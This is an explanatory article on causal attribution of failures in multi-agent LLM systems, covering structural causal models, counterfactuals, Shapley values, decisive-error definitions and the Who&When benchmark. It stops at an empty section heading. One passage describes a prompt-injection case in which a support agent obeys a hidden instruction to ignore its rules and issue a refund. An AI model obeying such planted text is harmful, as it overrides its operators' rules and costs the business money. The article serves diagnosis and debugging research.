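# Causal attribution in multi-agent LLM systems: finding which agent or step caused a failure, and why

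## Multi-agent runs, structural causal models and Shapley values

Causal attribution in multi-agent LLM systems means finding which agent and which step caused a group of language-model agents to fail at a task, and why that agent acted as it did. Developers use such groups for programming, research and questions that take many web searches. When a group returns a wrong answer, its developers usually have to work out what to repair from a long written record of what the agents did. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating this diagnosis in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and nearly all the research dates from 2025 and 2026. It borrows structural causal models, which grew out of the econometrics of the 1940s and 1950s, and the Shapley value, which comes from the game theory of the same period.

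### Agents, steps and logs

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and continues it, drawing each word fragment at random from probabilities it computes. An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model replies with a message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function (such as a web search or a refund) and gives its arguments. The software, not the model, executes the call, then adds the result to the history and prompts the model for its next action.

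*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents a run as a sequence: a starting state, an action and tool result $(a_k, o_k)$ for each step $k$, and a final score $y$ between 0 and 1 for the outcome. At step $k$, the agent acts from an exact state $s_k$, which consists of its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The action $a_k$ is a random draw from the model in that state, so the same model in the same state may act differently on a second draw.

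In a multi-agent system, several agents with different instructions and tools exchange messages about one task. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system that Zhang and colleagues studied, has five agents, including an Orchestrator, a WebSurfer that operates a browser and a FileSurfer that reads local files. Most work on attribution assumes a turn-based system, in which exactly one agent acts at each step. A method can then identify who caused a failure and when by giving a single pair, an agent and a step number.

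A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one execution from start to outcome. Its log is the written record. The simplest log is a list of entries, each with an agent's name and what that agent wrote. The logs that Zhang and colleagues collected have 5 to 10 steps for small systems that an algorithm had assembled, and 5 to 130 for Magentic-One. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which one early decision introduces the error. The goal is usually to find the step that *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest whose error ultimately makes the system fail.

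An ordinary log records what the agents wrote, but not the random draws behind it, the other things they might have written from the same state, or what happened inside the models. An agent's conduct can therefore be explained either from its behaviour or from the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes. A developer studying behaviour might find that an agent approves any price whose accompanying message contains the word "verified", and confirm this by deleting the word and running the agent again. This experiment can show that the approval depends on the word, but not which internal computation makes it so. To find that computation, a researcher has to measure or alter the model's internal activity while it produces the action. An agent's own written account of its reasons counts as behaviour, since it is more output from the same model and may not match the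 computation. Most failure attribution relies on behaviour, partly because many agents run on commercial models whose weights their users cannot inspect.

### Where a failure shows and where it starts

The step at which a failure becomes visible is often not the step that caused it. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund function and writes a confirmation. The function call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier. The confirmation comes after the refund and does not contribute to the harm.

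With several agents, the distance between an error and its visible effect can grow, since one agent's mistake becomes another's input. *DeFA* (2026) traces an example in one of the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. The WebSurfer agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, the Assistant agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The human annotators put the error at step 16, three steps before the wrong count appears. For this reason, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the step that exposes the failure only as a starting point for tracing dependencies backwards.

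Tracing an error backwards requires a rule for when to stop. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) includes one. If a step received valid input and still produced a wrong output, the error began there, and if a fault in an earlier step accounts for the wrong output, the error came from upstream. This rule suits an agent that computes something from its input, but on its own it fits badly with an agent whose job is to catch bad input. When a checker approves a wrong figure, the rule always places the error upstream because the checker's input was already wrong, even though the checker was supposed to catch it.

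### A searcher, a checker and a writer

A small invented system shows the difficulty. A user asks for the current price of a product. At step 1, a searcher finds a page and returns an outdated price. At step 2, a checker skips its check, although its instructions are to confirm the date of every price and replace any that is out of date. At step 3, a writer puts the price into the answer. The failure appears at step 3, although the writer followed its instructions with the only price it had.

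The answer is wrong only if both the searcher and the checker go wrong. Suppose that each of them, when someone redraws its action independently of the other's, goes wrong with probability 0.3. A fresh run then has four possible courses:

| Searcher | Checker | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| current price | checks | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | right |
| outdated price | checks | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | right |
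| current price | skips the check | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | right |
| outdated price | skips the check | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | wrong |

So the system fails in 9% of runs, while at least one agent goes wrong in 51% of them. Shah built a synthetic test of an attribution method with the same structure, in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail. The structure also matches a much older puzzle about fires, which need both a struck match and oxygen. Treating the two agents as independent is a simplification, since a real checker reads the searcher's message and may well be more careless when the message sounds confident.

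### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines a structural causal model (SCM) as a set $V$ of variables that the model explains, a set $U$ of background variables that it leaves unexplained, and a set $F$ of functions that assign each variable in $V$ a value based on the other variables in $V$ and on $U$. The values of $U$ determine the values of $V$, so a probability distribution over $U$ also determines one over $V$.

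For the price example, let $S = 1$ mean that the searcher returns an outdated price, $C = 1$ that the checker skips its check, and $Y = 1$ that the answer is wrong. Let $U_S$ and $U_C$ be two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for the luck of the draw in the two models. The SCM is

$$S = 1 \text{ if } U_S < 0.3, \text{ otherwise } 0$$
$$C = 1 \text{ if } U_C < 0.3, \text{ otherwise } 0$$
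$$Y = S \times C$$

The writer needs no equation because it passes on whatever it receives. Each equation works in only one direction. $Y$ takes its value from $S$ and $C$, so correcting the final answer by hand would not change what the searcher found.

Observing means selecting the runs in which an event happened and counting how many of them failed. Among runs in which the checker skipped its check, 30% fail. Intervening means making the event happen. Pearl writes this as $do(C = 1)$, which means replacing the checker's equation with the constant 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The system then also fails 30% of the time, so observing and intervening give the same failure rate in this model.

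That agreement depends on the two agents erring independently. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with each agent erring 10% of the time, and half are hard, with each erring 50% of the time. Each agent still errs in 30% of runs overall. But a run in which the checker skipped its check is now probably a hard one, and the searcher is wrong in about 43% of such runs (0.13 divided by 0.3). The observed failure rate when the checker skips is therefore 43%, whereas forcing it to skip on every task would give a rate of 30%. Logs directly provide only the observed rate. An agent whose mistakes often accompany failure may be doing less damage than the logs suggest, because hard tasks make all the agents more likely to err.

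A counterfactual question is narrower than either. It is about what would have happened in this particular run, given how it went, if one thing had been different. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses a guessing game to separate this question from intervention. A player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the fall of a fair coin and loses a dollar otherwise. Either guess wins half the time, so no experiment will find that the choice of guess affects the expected winnings. Yet a player who has just won can safely say that the other guess would have lost, because the win reveals how the coin fell and the counterfactual keeps that result fixed. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual* makes the same point about dice, where one has to know whether the altered game gets "the same" roll or a new one.

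Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the values of the background variables from what happened. Action replaces the equation for the variable being changed with the chosen value. Prediction computes the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred background values.

In their textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the procedure to a student called Joe. Their model has three variables: time spent in an after-school programme ($X$), homework ($H$) and exam score ($Y$), each measured in standard deviations from the average.

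$$H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

Joe has $X = 0.5$, $H = 1$ and $Y = 1.5$. What would he have scored had he done twice the homework?

1. Abduction: the equation for $H$ gives $U_H = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and the equation for $Y$ gives $U_Y = 1.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.75$. The second number is whatever else lifts Joe's score, such as talent or a good night's sleep.
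2. Action: strike out the equation for $H$ and set $H = 2$.
3. Prediction: $Y = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.75 = 1.90$.

Joe would have scored 1.90 instead of 1.5. Applying the intervention $do(H = 2)$ to all students gives an average score of 0.8, because the background terms average to zero. Joe's score of 1.90 differs from that average only because abduction keeps his own background terms in the altered world.

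The same steps apply to the failed price run. Both agents went wrong, so abduction gives $U_S$ and $U_C$ both below 0.3. Action sets $C = 0$, and prediction gives $Y = 0$, so the run would have succeeded if the checker had done its job. By the same calculation, it would also have succeeded if the searcher had done its job.

When we know less about a run, the answer becomes a probability. Suppose we know only that a run succeeded, and we want the chance that it would have failed had the checker skipped its check. It would have failed if the searcher had returned an outdated price, which happened in 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%, of successful runs. The intervention $do(C = 1)$ on fresh runs gives a failure rate of 30%. The gap can be much wider. In an example from Pearl, a fire needs both a match and oxygen, and a separate fair coin decides whether each is present. Striking a match then starts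 a fire half the time. But if we know only that there is no fire now, the chance that a match would have started one is a third. If a single coin decides both, so that match and oxygen are always present or absent together, that chance falls to zero, because the absence of fire means there was no oxygen.

Computing a counterfactual requires both the equations and the distribution of the background variables. Developers of agent systems have the equations in a usable form, because they can put a model back into a state and run it. But they usually lack the background variables, which here are the random draws the model makes when it samples. The log does not record these draws, and running the model again produces new ones. Some methods leave abduction to a language model's judgement, including a prompt called Abduct-Act-Predict, named after Pearl's three steps. Others restore the recorded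 history up to some step and accept new draws from there on, so the result is an intervention in a partly fixed run and not, strictly, a counterfactual about the original.

### Dividing an outcome among participants

In the price run, correcting either the searcher or the checker alone would have prevented the failure. By this counterfactual test, each looks fully responsible, and their shares add up to 200% of the failure. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing an outcome without counting it twice. Lloyd Shapley devised it for games in which groups of players, called coalitions, earn a payoff together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

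The rule starts from a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(T)$ of every possible coalition $T$. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives a formula for player $i$'s share of the payoff among $n$ players, which is equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-1-|T|)!}{n!}\,[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution, which is what the coalition earns with player $i$ minus what it earns without. The sum runs over all coalitions $T$ that do not contain $i$, including the empty one, and $|T|$ is the number of players in $T$. If the players enter a room one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the members of $T$, and no one else, enter before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in payoff when $i$ enters, taken over all orders. With three players there are six orders.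 Player $i$ enters first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once behind each of the others. The weights are therefore 1/3 for entering an empty room, 1/3 for joining both others, and 1/6 for joining each of them singly. "At random" in Shapley's phrase thus refers to a random order of arrival, so $i$ is equally likely to join a coalition of any size, but individual coalitions are not all equally likely.

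Sobolev gives three axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Efficiency means that the players' shares add up to the payoff of the full group, and in Sobolev's version it also ensures that players who never affect the payoff get nothing. Symmetry means that two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares. Linearity means that when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

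For a failed run, the players are agents or steps, and the payoff $v$ can be the probability of failure. Shah takes a coalition to be the set of steps that keep their recorded actions while the model redraws the others. In the price example, failure is certain when both the searcher and the checker keep their recorded actions, and has probability 0.09 when both are redrawn. The Shapley values divide the difference, 0.91, and by symmetry each agent gets half. But $v$ could also be the failure rate after deleting an agent or swapping in a better model, and each choice can produce different shares from the same run. Efficiency holds for every choice, so shares that add up correctly don't show that the developer chose the right $v$.

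## What it means for one step to have caused a failure

### The decisive error

Shapley values spread a failure over several agents. Most work on failure attribution instead asks for one agent and one step, and much of it builds on a definition from Zhang and colleagues. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. A mistake is a pair $(i, t)$, meaning that agent $i$ acts at step $t$ and its action is wrong. To test a mistake, replace the action with a correct one and keep everything before step $t$ as it was. The definition also has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success:

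$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl[1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr]$$

The product equals 1 for a decisive error and 0 for any other mistake.

A run may contain several decisive errors, in which case Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the principal cause:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : \Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

In the price run, correcting either the searcher or the checker would have fixed the answer, so both made decisive errors. The rule selects the searcher because it acted first. The writer is not a candidate because it made no mistake, although rewriting its message with the current price would also have fixed the answer.

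*Who Broke the System?* (2026) leaves out that last condition and assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at every step. If the ideal action isn't limited to what the agent could have known, the first agent to act could announce the right answer, and the earliest-step rule would blame step 1 in run after run. *ReCast* (2026) requires the corrective action to be "feasible", but that helps only once someone has decided what was feasible.

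Choosing the earliest error is a convention that guarantees a single label. *ReCast* calls every other step "non-root" and notes that these steps may contain errors too. The convention has a practical benefit, since fixing the first error keeps later agents from working with bad input. But a developer who added a checker to catch bad searches may learn more from the checker's mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) somewhat supports this view. In 62% of 3,211 failed runs, the agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after a correction, and failures of repair and agreement outnumbered isolated first mistakes. However, these figures count labels and don't measure how many runs better repair would have saved.

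Zhang and colleagues' own instructions to annotators differ from the formula. Annotators first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent. An annotator who thinks that skipping a required check is worse than finding a stale page would choose the checker. Choosing between the two is a judgment about responsibility that no causal test could settle. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* resolves such ties with preset principles that favour the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on.

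*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that failures generally have several plausible attributions. Its evidence is that human experts disagree about which step was responsible, and that one language model's repeated answers vary in much the same way. The disagreement could also mean that the logs are hard to read. Still, in the price run, two careful annotators could name different agents and both be right about what would have corrected the answer. *DoVer* (2025) describes another difficulty with long runs, which is that a system may plan, fail, and start again several times within one session. Each attempt can have its own decisive error, so asking for a single step across all of them is "intrinsically ambiguous".

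### What happens after the correction

Taken literally, the clause about later actions makes nearly every mistake decisive. Zhang and colleagues can't have meant this, because they also say that not every mistake leads to failure. Suppose a searcher misspells the product's name, notices, and searches again successfully, but the writer later misquotes the price. If we correct the misspelling and then ensure that all later actions are correct, the misquotation disappears too and the run succeeds, so the harmless misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error.

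A narrower reading lets later actions change only as far as the correction requires. The writer would copy the new price, but any unrelated mistake would remain. This seems closer to the intended meaning, but someone must then judge which later errors depended on the corrected step, which is much of what the definition was supposed to determine.

The alternative is to let the same fallible agents continue. *Who Broke the System?* re-simulates the rest of the run under the same policies, and *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes every step after the replaced one. The agents may now make new mistakes or avoid old ones, so a correction changes the probability of failure, and we need to know what that probability would have been without it. For the price run, the figures are:

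| Replay from | Failure rate with the original action | Failure rate with the corrected action |
|---|---|---|
| step 1, searcher | 30% | 0% |
| step 2, checker | 100% | 0% |

The failure rate is 30% because a replay from step 1 resamples the checker's action, and the checker catches the outdated price 70% of the time. Correcting the searcher therefore reduces the failure rate by 30 percentage points, while correcting the checker reduces it by 100. The earliest-step rule still selects the searcher, but choosing the step with the largest effect would select the checker.

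Replaying each step only once can also give the wrong label by chance. Suppose the writer misquotes the price in one run out of five. A developer who tries each correction once and takes the earliest success will blame the searcher with probability 0.8 and the checker with probability 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). With probability 0.04, both replays fail and the developer finds no decisive error.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows, regardless of what a correction would have achieved. In the original price run that action is the checker's, because the system still had a 70% chance of a right answer after the searcher's error. Shah's replay method has a related rule for finding the point at which a run's outcome becomes fixed. *CORRECT* (2025) treats making failure inevitable as equivalent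 to being an error whose correction would bring success. It informally describes errors that make success impossible, but its formula picks out errors whose correction would bring success. The searcher's error satisfies the formula but not the description.

### When no single correction helps

In a variant of the task, the user wants the total cost including delivery. One searcher returns an outdated price and another returns the wrong delivery charge. Either error alone makes the total wrong, so correcting only one does not fix the answer. The set $C(\tau)$ is then empty, although both searchers plainly caused the failure.

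*DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if the outcome has degrees, for instance if a total off by $2 counts as better than one off by $10. If an answer can only be right or wrong, neither correction reduces the failure, so the rule can't choose between them.

It is unclear how often a failed run has several sufficient causes. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides coordination into four stages and finds faults at two or more of them in 67% of failed runs. But these faults need not each be a sufficient cause, because a fault at one stage may lead to a fault at the next. Failures at the third stage, where agents integrate information, never occurred alone.

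Researchers on actual causation, who study what caused a particular event, have a more general test. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use a version due to Halpern and Pearl. To test whether $X$ caused an event, we may also change some other variables, which form the witness set $W$. Two conditions must hold for some choice of $W$ and of the new values:

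1. Changing $X$ and $W$ together prevents the event.
2. Changing $W$ alone, in whole or in part, does not prevent it.

An actual cause is a minimal set of variables that passes the test. For the price error in the delivery example, let $W$ contain the delivery charge. Correcting both figures gives the right total, but correcting only the delivery charge does not, so the price error is an actual cause. The delivery error is also an actual cause, by the same argument.

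Nashed and colleagues then score a cause's responsibility as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of variables in the witness set. Each error in the delivery example gets 1/2, and with three independently sufficient errors each would get 1/3. In the original price run, the searcher and the checker each get 1, since either correction works without any other change. These scores needn't add up to 1, but they do distinguish the two runs. Shapley shares would be half and half in both, if the payoff is failure and agents outside a coalition act correctly.

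The test depends on which variables we allow to be causes. In Nashed and colleagues' example of a house fire, we would normally treat the oxygen as a background condition and so never name it as a cause. Failure attribution involves the same kind of choice. *ReCast*, for example, considers only models' actions, so a web page that displayed last year's price could never count as the root cause.

Nashed and colleagues built an algorithm, MeanRESP, that averages responsibility over many witness sets. They designed it for Markov decision processes (MDPs), models of step-by-step decisions in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. MeanRESP takes a decision the agent made and asks which features of its situation were responsible. For a feature $X$, it changes a witness set of $\beta$ other features and checks that the decision stays the same. It then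 changes $X$ as well and sees whether the decision flips. When the algorithm samples these changes at random, the expected score is

$$\rho_X = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(x_p)}{1+\beta}\,\bigl(\phi(x_p) - \phi(x_m)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the agent makes the same decision as before and 0 if not, $x_p$ is the situation with only the witness features changed, and $x_m$ is the situation with $X$ changed too. Without the fraction, the formula would estimate the Shapley value. The fraction gives less weight to cases that required many other changes, so a single feature's responsibility never exceeds its Shapley value.

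MeanRESP serves a different purpose from the decisive-error definition. Nashed and colleagues stress that their method cannot explain why an action with random consequences led to a particular outcome. It could in principle help explain why the checker skipped its check, but not why the run failed. They tested it on MDPs, neural-network policies and classifiers, but not on LLM agents. To apply it to LLM agents, someone would first have to decide what counts as a feature of a long prompt.

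### Abduction for language models

Replaying the price run from step 1 gives the checker new random draws. Pearl's abduction would keep the original draws, so both errors would have the same full effect. To compute this for a real agent, we need to know its original draws.

A language model's luck lies in its choice of tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe how earlier work wrote that choice as a structural equation. The model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\lambda_v$, which depends on the text so far. Add an independent random number $U_v$ to each score and take the token with the highest total:

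$$x = \arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v + U_v)$$

If each $U_v$ follows a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Abduction then means inferring the $U_v$ from the token that appeared. We know only that this token had the highest total, which many sets of values could produce. Abduction therefore gives a probability distribution over the noise, and the counterfactual stays partly random.

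The Gumbel equation is also an assumption. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that structural models of a multi-agent MDP can agree on every observable probability and still give different counterfactuals. In the original equations, for example, the checker skips its check whenever $U_C < 0.3$. Suppose instead that it skips when $U_C < 0.3$ after an outdated price and when $U_C > 0.7$ after a current one. In both versions it skips 30% of the time, whatever the searcher found, so we can't learn which is right from any number of replays. But if the checker skipped in a run with an outdated price, then with a current price it would have skipped under the original equations and checked under the alternative.

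Pona and colleagues' main objection is that tokens are the wrong thing to preserve in a counterfactual. Token-level abduction, which infers the noise from an observed token, always makes that token more likely in the counterfactual, even if it now means something else. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. Abduction raises the probability of option 2, so a cautious agent becomes more likely to act recklessly. Recording the model's random numbers would not help, because the error comes from reusing them when the options have different meanings.

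Their alternative, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action in its context, such as cautious or courageous. The inference has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, not behind the observed token.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each meaning would be in the new situation.
3. Turn meanings back into actions, by giving each action a share of its meaning's probability in proportion to how likely the model was to choose it anyway.

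In the lion example, suppose the model would normally choose option 1 with probability 0.3, option 2 with 0.5 and option 3 with 0.2 (these numbers are invented). Options 1 and 3 are cautious, and option 2 is facing the lion. If the second step gives caution a probability of 0.9, option 1 gets 0.9 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.54, option 3 gets 0.36, and option 2 gets the remaining 0.1. The method only needs samples from the model, so it also works when the weights are private. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging over the noise, before any observation, gives the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation, as a counterfactual method should.

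The experiments used small models. In one, GPT2-XL continued 250 short biographies after an intervention on its internal activity that shifted the text from men to women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with abstract counterfactuals and in 40% with token-level ones. When an auxiliary language model found the categories of meaning itself, without labels for profession, the rates were 12% and 38%. The comparison favours the abstract method by design, because that method conditions on the property the test measures, and nobody knows what the right counterfactual biography would be. The test closest to an agent at work used illustrative scenes from text adventure games and a model of about a billion parameters. None of the experiments involved several agents exchanging messages. To apply the method to the checker, a developer would also have to choose which meaning to preserve.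 "Skipped the check" and "trusted a confident colleague" both fairly describe what the checker did, and they could lead to different counterfactuals.

### Total and direct effects

Even a correct counterfactual does not explain how an action had its effect. In the price run, correcting the searcher fixes the answer only because the writer then copies a different price. If the writer's text stayed as it was in the failed run, the answer would still be wrong. The total effect of a change includes every later response to it, whereas the direct effect excludes those responses by keeping the later agents' outputs as they were. The searcher's total effect is therefore the whole failure, and its direct effect is zero.

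Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, split a total effect between the later agents and the environment. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome and $Y_a$ the outcome had the agent taken action $a$ instead. They add a hybrid outcome $Y_I$, in which the later agents act as they would have acted after the change, but the environment still receives the original action. With averages over the inferred noise, the total effect is

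$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - Y = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - Y\bigr) - \bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a]\bigr)$$

The hybrid cancels out, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the effect that travels through the later agents' behaviour. The second, with its minus sign, is the part that travels through the environment. Simply adding the agents' part to the direct effect doesn't generally give the total, because how much a change in the environment matters can depend on how the agents respond to it.

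Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments, a clinician can override them, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the estimated chance of success would have been 82%. About 37 of those 82 percentage points come from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 45 come from the change in the patient's condition.

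Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part among the agents using Shapley values. To compute these, they let the agents in each coalition respond to the change while the others repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis simulator, they examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed runs. The sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas Shapley shares add up to the joint effect by construction. For the environment's part, they score each state by how much knowing its random draws would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, the patient's condition at step 13 accounted for nearly all of the environment's part.

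An agent can get a high score without being at fault. In a second experiment, an LLM planner instructed two actors to deliver objects in a grid world. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a different object, and the planner responded with a new instruction. The planner scored zero because it could affect the world only through the actor, which received the full score. By the same calculation, if we corrected the searcher in the price run, the writer would get all of the agents' part for copying what it received. An orchestrator that only sends instructions would also tend to score zero. To assign blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining the scores with a judgement about what each agent could have foreseen. If the clinician could foresee the effect on the patient but not the AI's later responses, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

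The planner was the only LLM in these experiments. The grid world's two actors were trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers knew the probabilities that governed both environments. To compute the counterfactuals, they also had to assume that the noise variables were independent and that noise affected outcomes in a restricted way. We have no such model for a group of LLM agents exchanging free text, so to compute these scores for the price run, we would first have to solve the abduction problem for all three agents.

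## Benchmarks with known answers: human labels and planted errors

Nobody can yet compute exact counterfactuals for a group of LLM agents, so researchers usually grade attribution methods against an answer fixed in advance. Either experts read the log of a failed run and label the step they hold responsible, or researchers plant an error at a known step of a successful run and keep the result if the run now fails. Human labels describe real failures, but they depend on the expert's guess about what correcting the step would have changed. Planted errors have a known location, but agents may not make such errors on their own.

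### How three experts labelled Who&When

Human labels usually come from Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of a decisive error. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Magentic-One produced 58 of them, and the other 126 each come from a different team of agents, which an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled for a single question. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical questions that take web searches, files and several steps of reasoning to answer. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

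Three experts on AI agents divided the runs equally among themselves. For each run, an expert named the responsible agent and step, wrote down the reason, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had browsed the web without finding a fact it needed, the expert had to visit the same pages to check whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

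The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They voted on one another's uncertain cases and discussed the ones they still disagreed about until all three agreed. Finally, each expert reviewed another's labels, and the group discussed any discrepancy and relabelled the run if necessary.

This procedure gives every run one label, but it doesn't show how often two experts working separately would agree, because only one expert labelled each run at first and the reviewer started from that label. The experts also didn't correct a step and run the system again, so each label is an untested prediction about what that correction would change.

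### Three prompts for an LLM judge

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could reproduce the labels. They tried three prompts:

- **All at once.** The model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and decides after each whether it contains a mistake. The first step it judges mistaken is its answer.
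- **Binary search.** The model reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven such decisions.

They ran each prompt twice, once with the correct answer to the user's question and once without it. With GPT-4o as the judge, the averages of the two settings were as follows, in per cent:

| Prompt | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Step, Magentic-One runs |
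|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Later work usually quotes two accuracy figures from 2025: 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Both are averages over the two kinds of system, but they come from different prompts. With the prompt that gave everything at once, accuracy was 53.5% for agents but only 8.7% for steps, below the 11.6% expected from random guessing. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy was 14.2% for steps and about a third for agents. The step scores also rest on few correct answers, as the best single result on Magentic-One, 8.77%, amounts to about five runs.

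Zhang and colleagues suggest that identifying the agent requires a view of the whole conversation, while finding the step requires close attention to one part of it. The results of a combined method fit this explanation. The model first read the whole conversation to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's actions step by step. On Magentic-One, this method found 12.3% of the faulty steps, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, and used 1.7 times as many tokens. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, step-level accuracy was near zero for all three prompts.

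Giving the model the correct answer to the user's question improved attribution in most cases. On CaptainAgent runs, it raised the step-by-step prompt's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 15.3% to 25.5%. The paper states that it helped in every case, but its table shows two exceptions and a tie.

A developer may not need the exact step. If an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, reading the log all at once scores 43% on Magentic-One and overtakes reading it step by step, which scores 34%. This tolerance is generous, though, because the median Magentic-One run has about 32 steps and the eleven-step window covers about a third of them.

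### Scores in 2026

All of these results are now history. *ReCast* repeated two of the prompts with newer models and compared them with several specialised methods. The step-level accuracies on Who&When, in per cent, include these:

| Method | Model | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| All at once | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0 | 19.0 |
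| Step by step | Qwen3.5-27B | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| Step by step | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8 | 21.3 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| Trained encoder | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4 | 33.3 |

None of the three models is its developer's strongest, so a plain prompt may do better today than the table shows. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, has an LLM build a causal graph from the log before looking for the error.

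The trained encoder, *ReCast*'s own method, was the most accurate of those the paper compared. It runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B without asking for a verdict, and records the model's internal activity at each step and how far that activity departs from the average in successful runs. A small network then learns from labelled failures to rank the responsible step first.

That network needs many more labelled failures than Who&When contains, and most of its training labels came from other LLMs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 new failed runs and picked the step they judged to have caused each failure. All the usable votes agreed for 766 runs, and two of the three agreed for another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, so model votes set 74% of the labels. The models read each log all at once, which was the least accurate method for identifying the step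 in 2025. If all three tend to miss the same kinds of error, they can agree on the wrong step.

Such errors can't inflate the Who&When scores directly, because humans labeled the test set. The encoder's lead on those labels suggests that the votes contain real information. But the training and test runs are closely related. Both datasets take questions from the validation sets of GAIA and AssistantBench, and both use CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. The encoder has probably trained on other attempts at many of its test questions, while a model that is only prompted has not.

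### A second reading of the same runs

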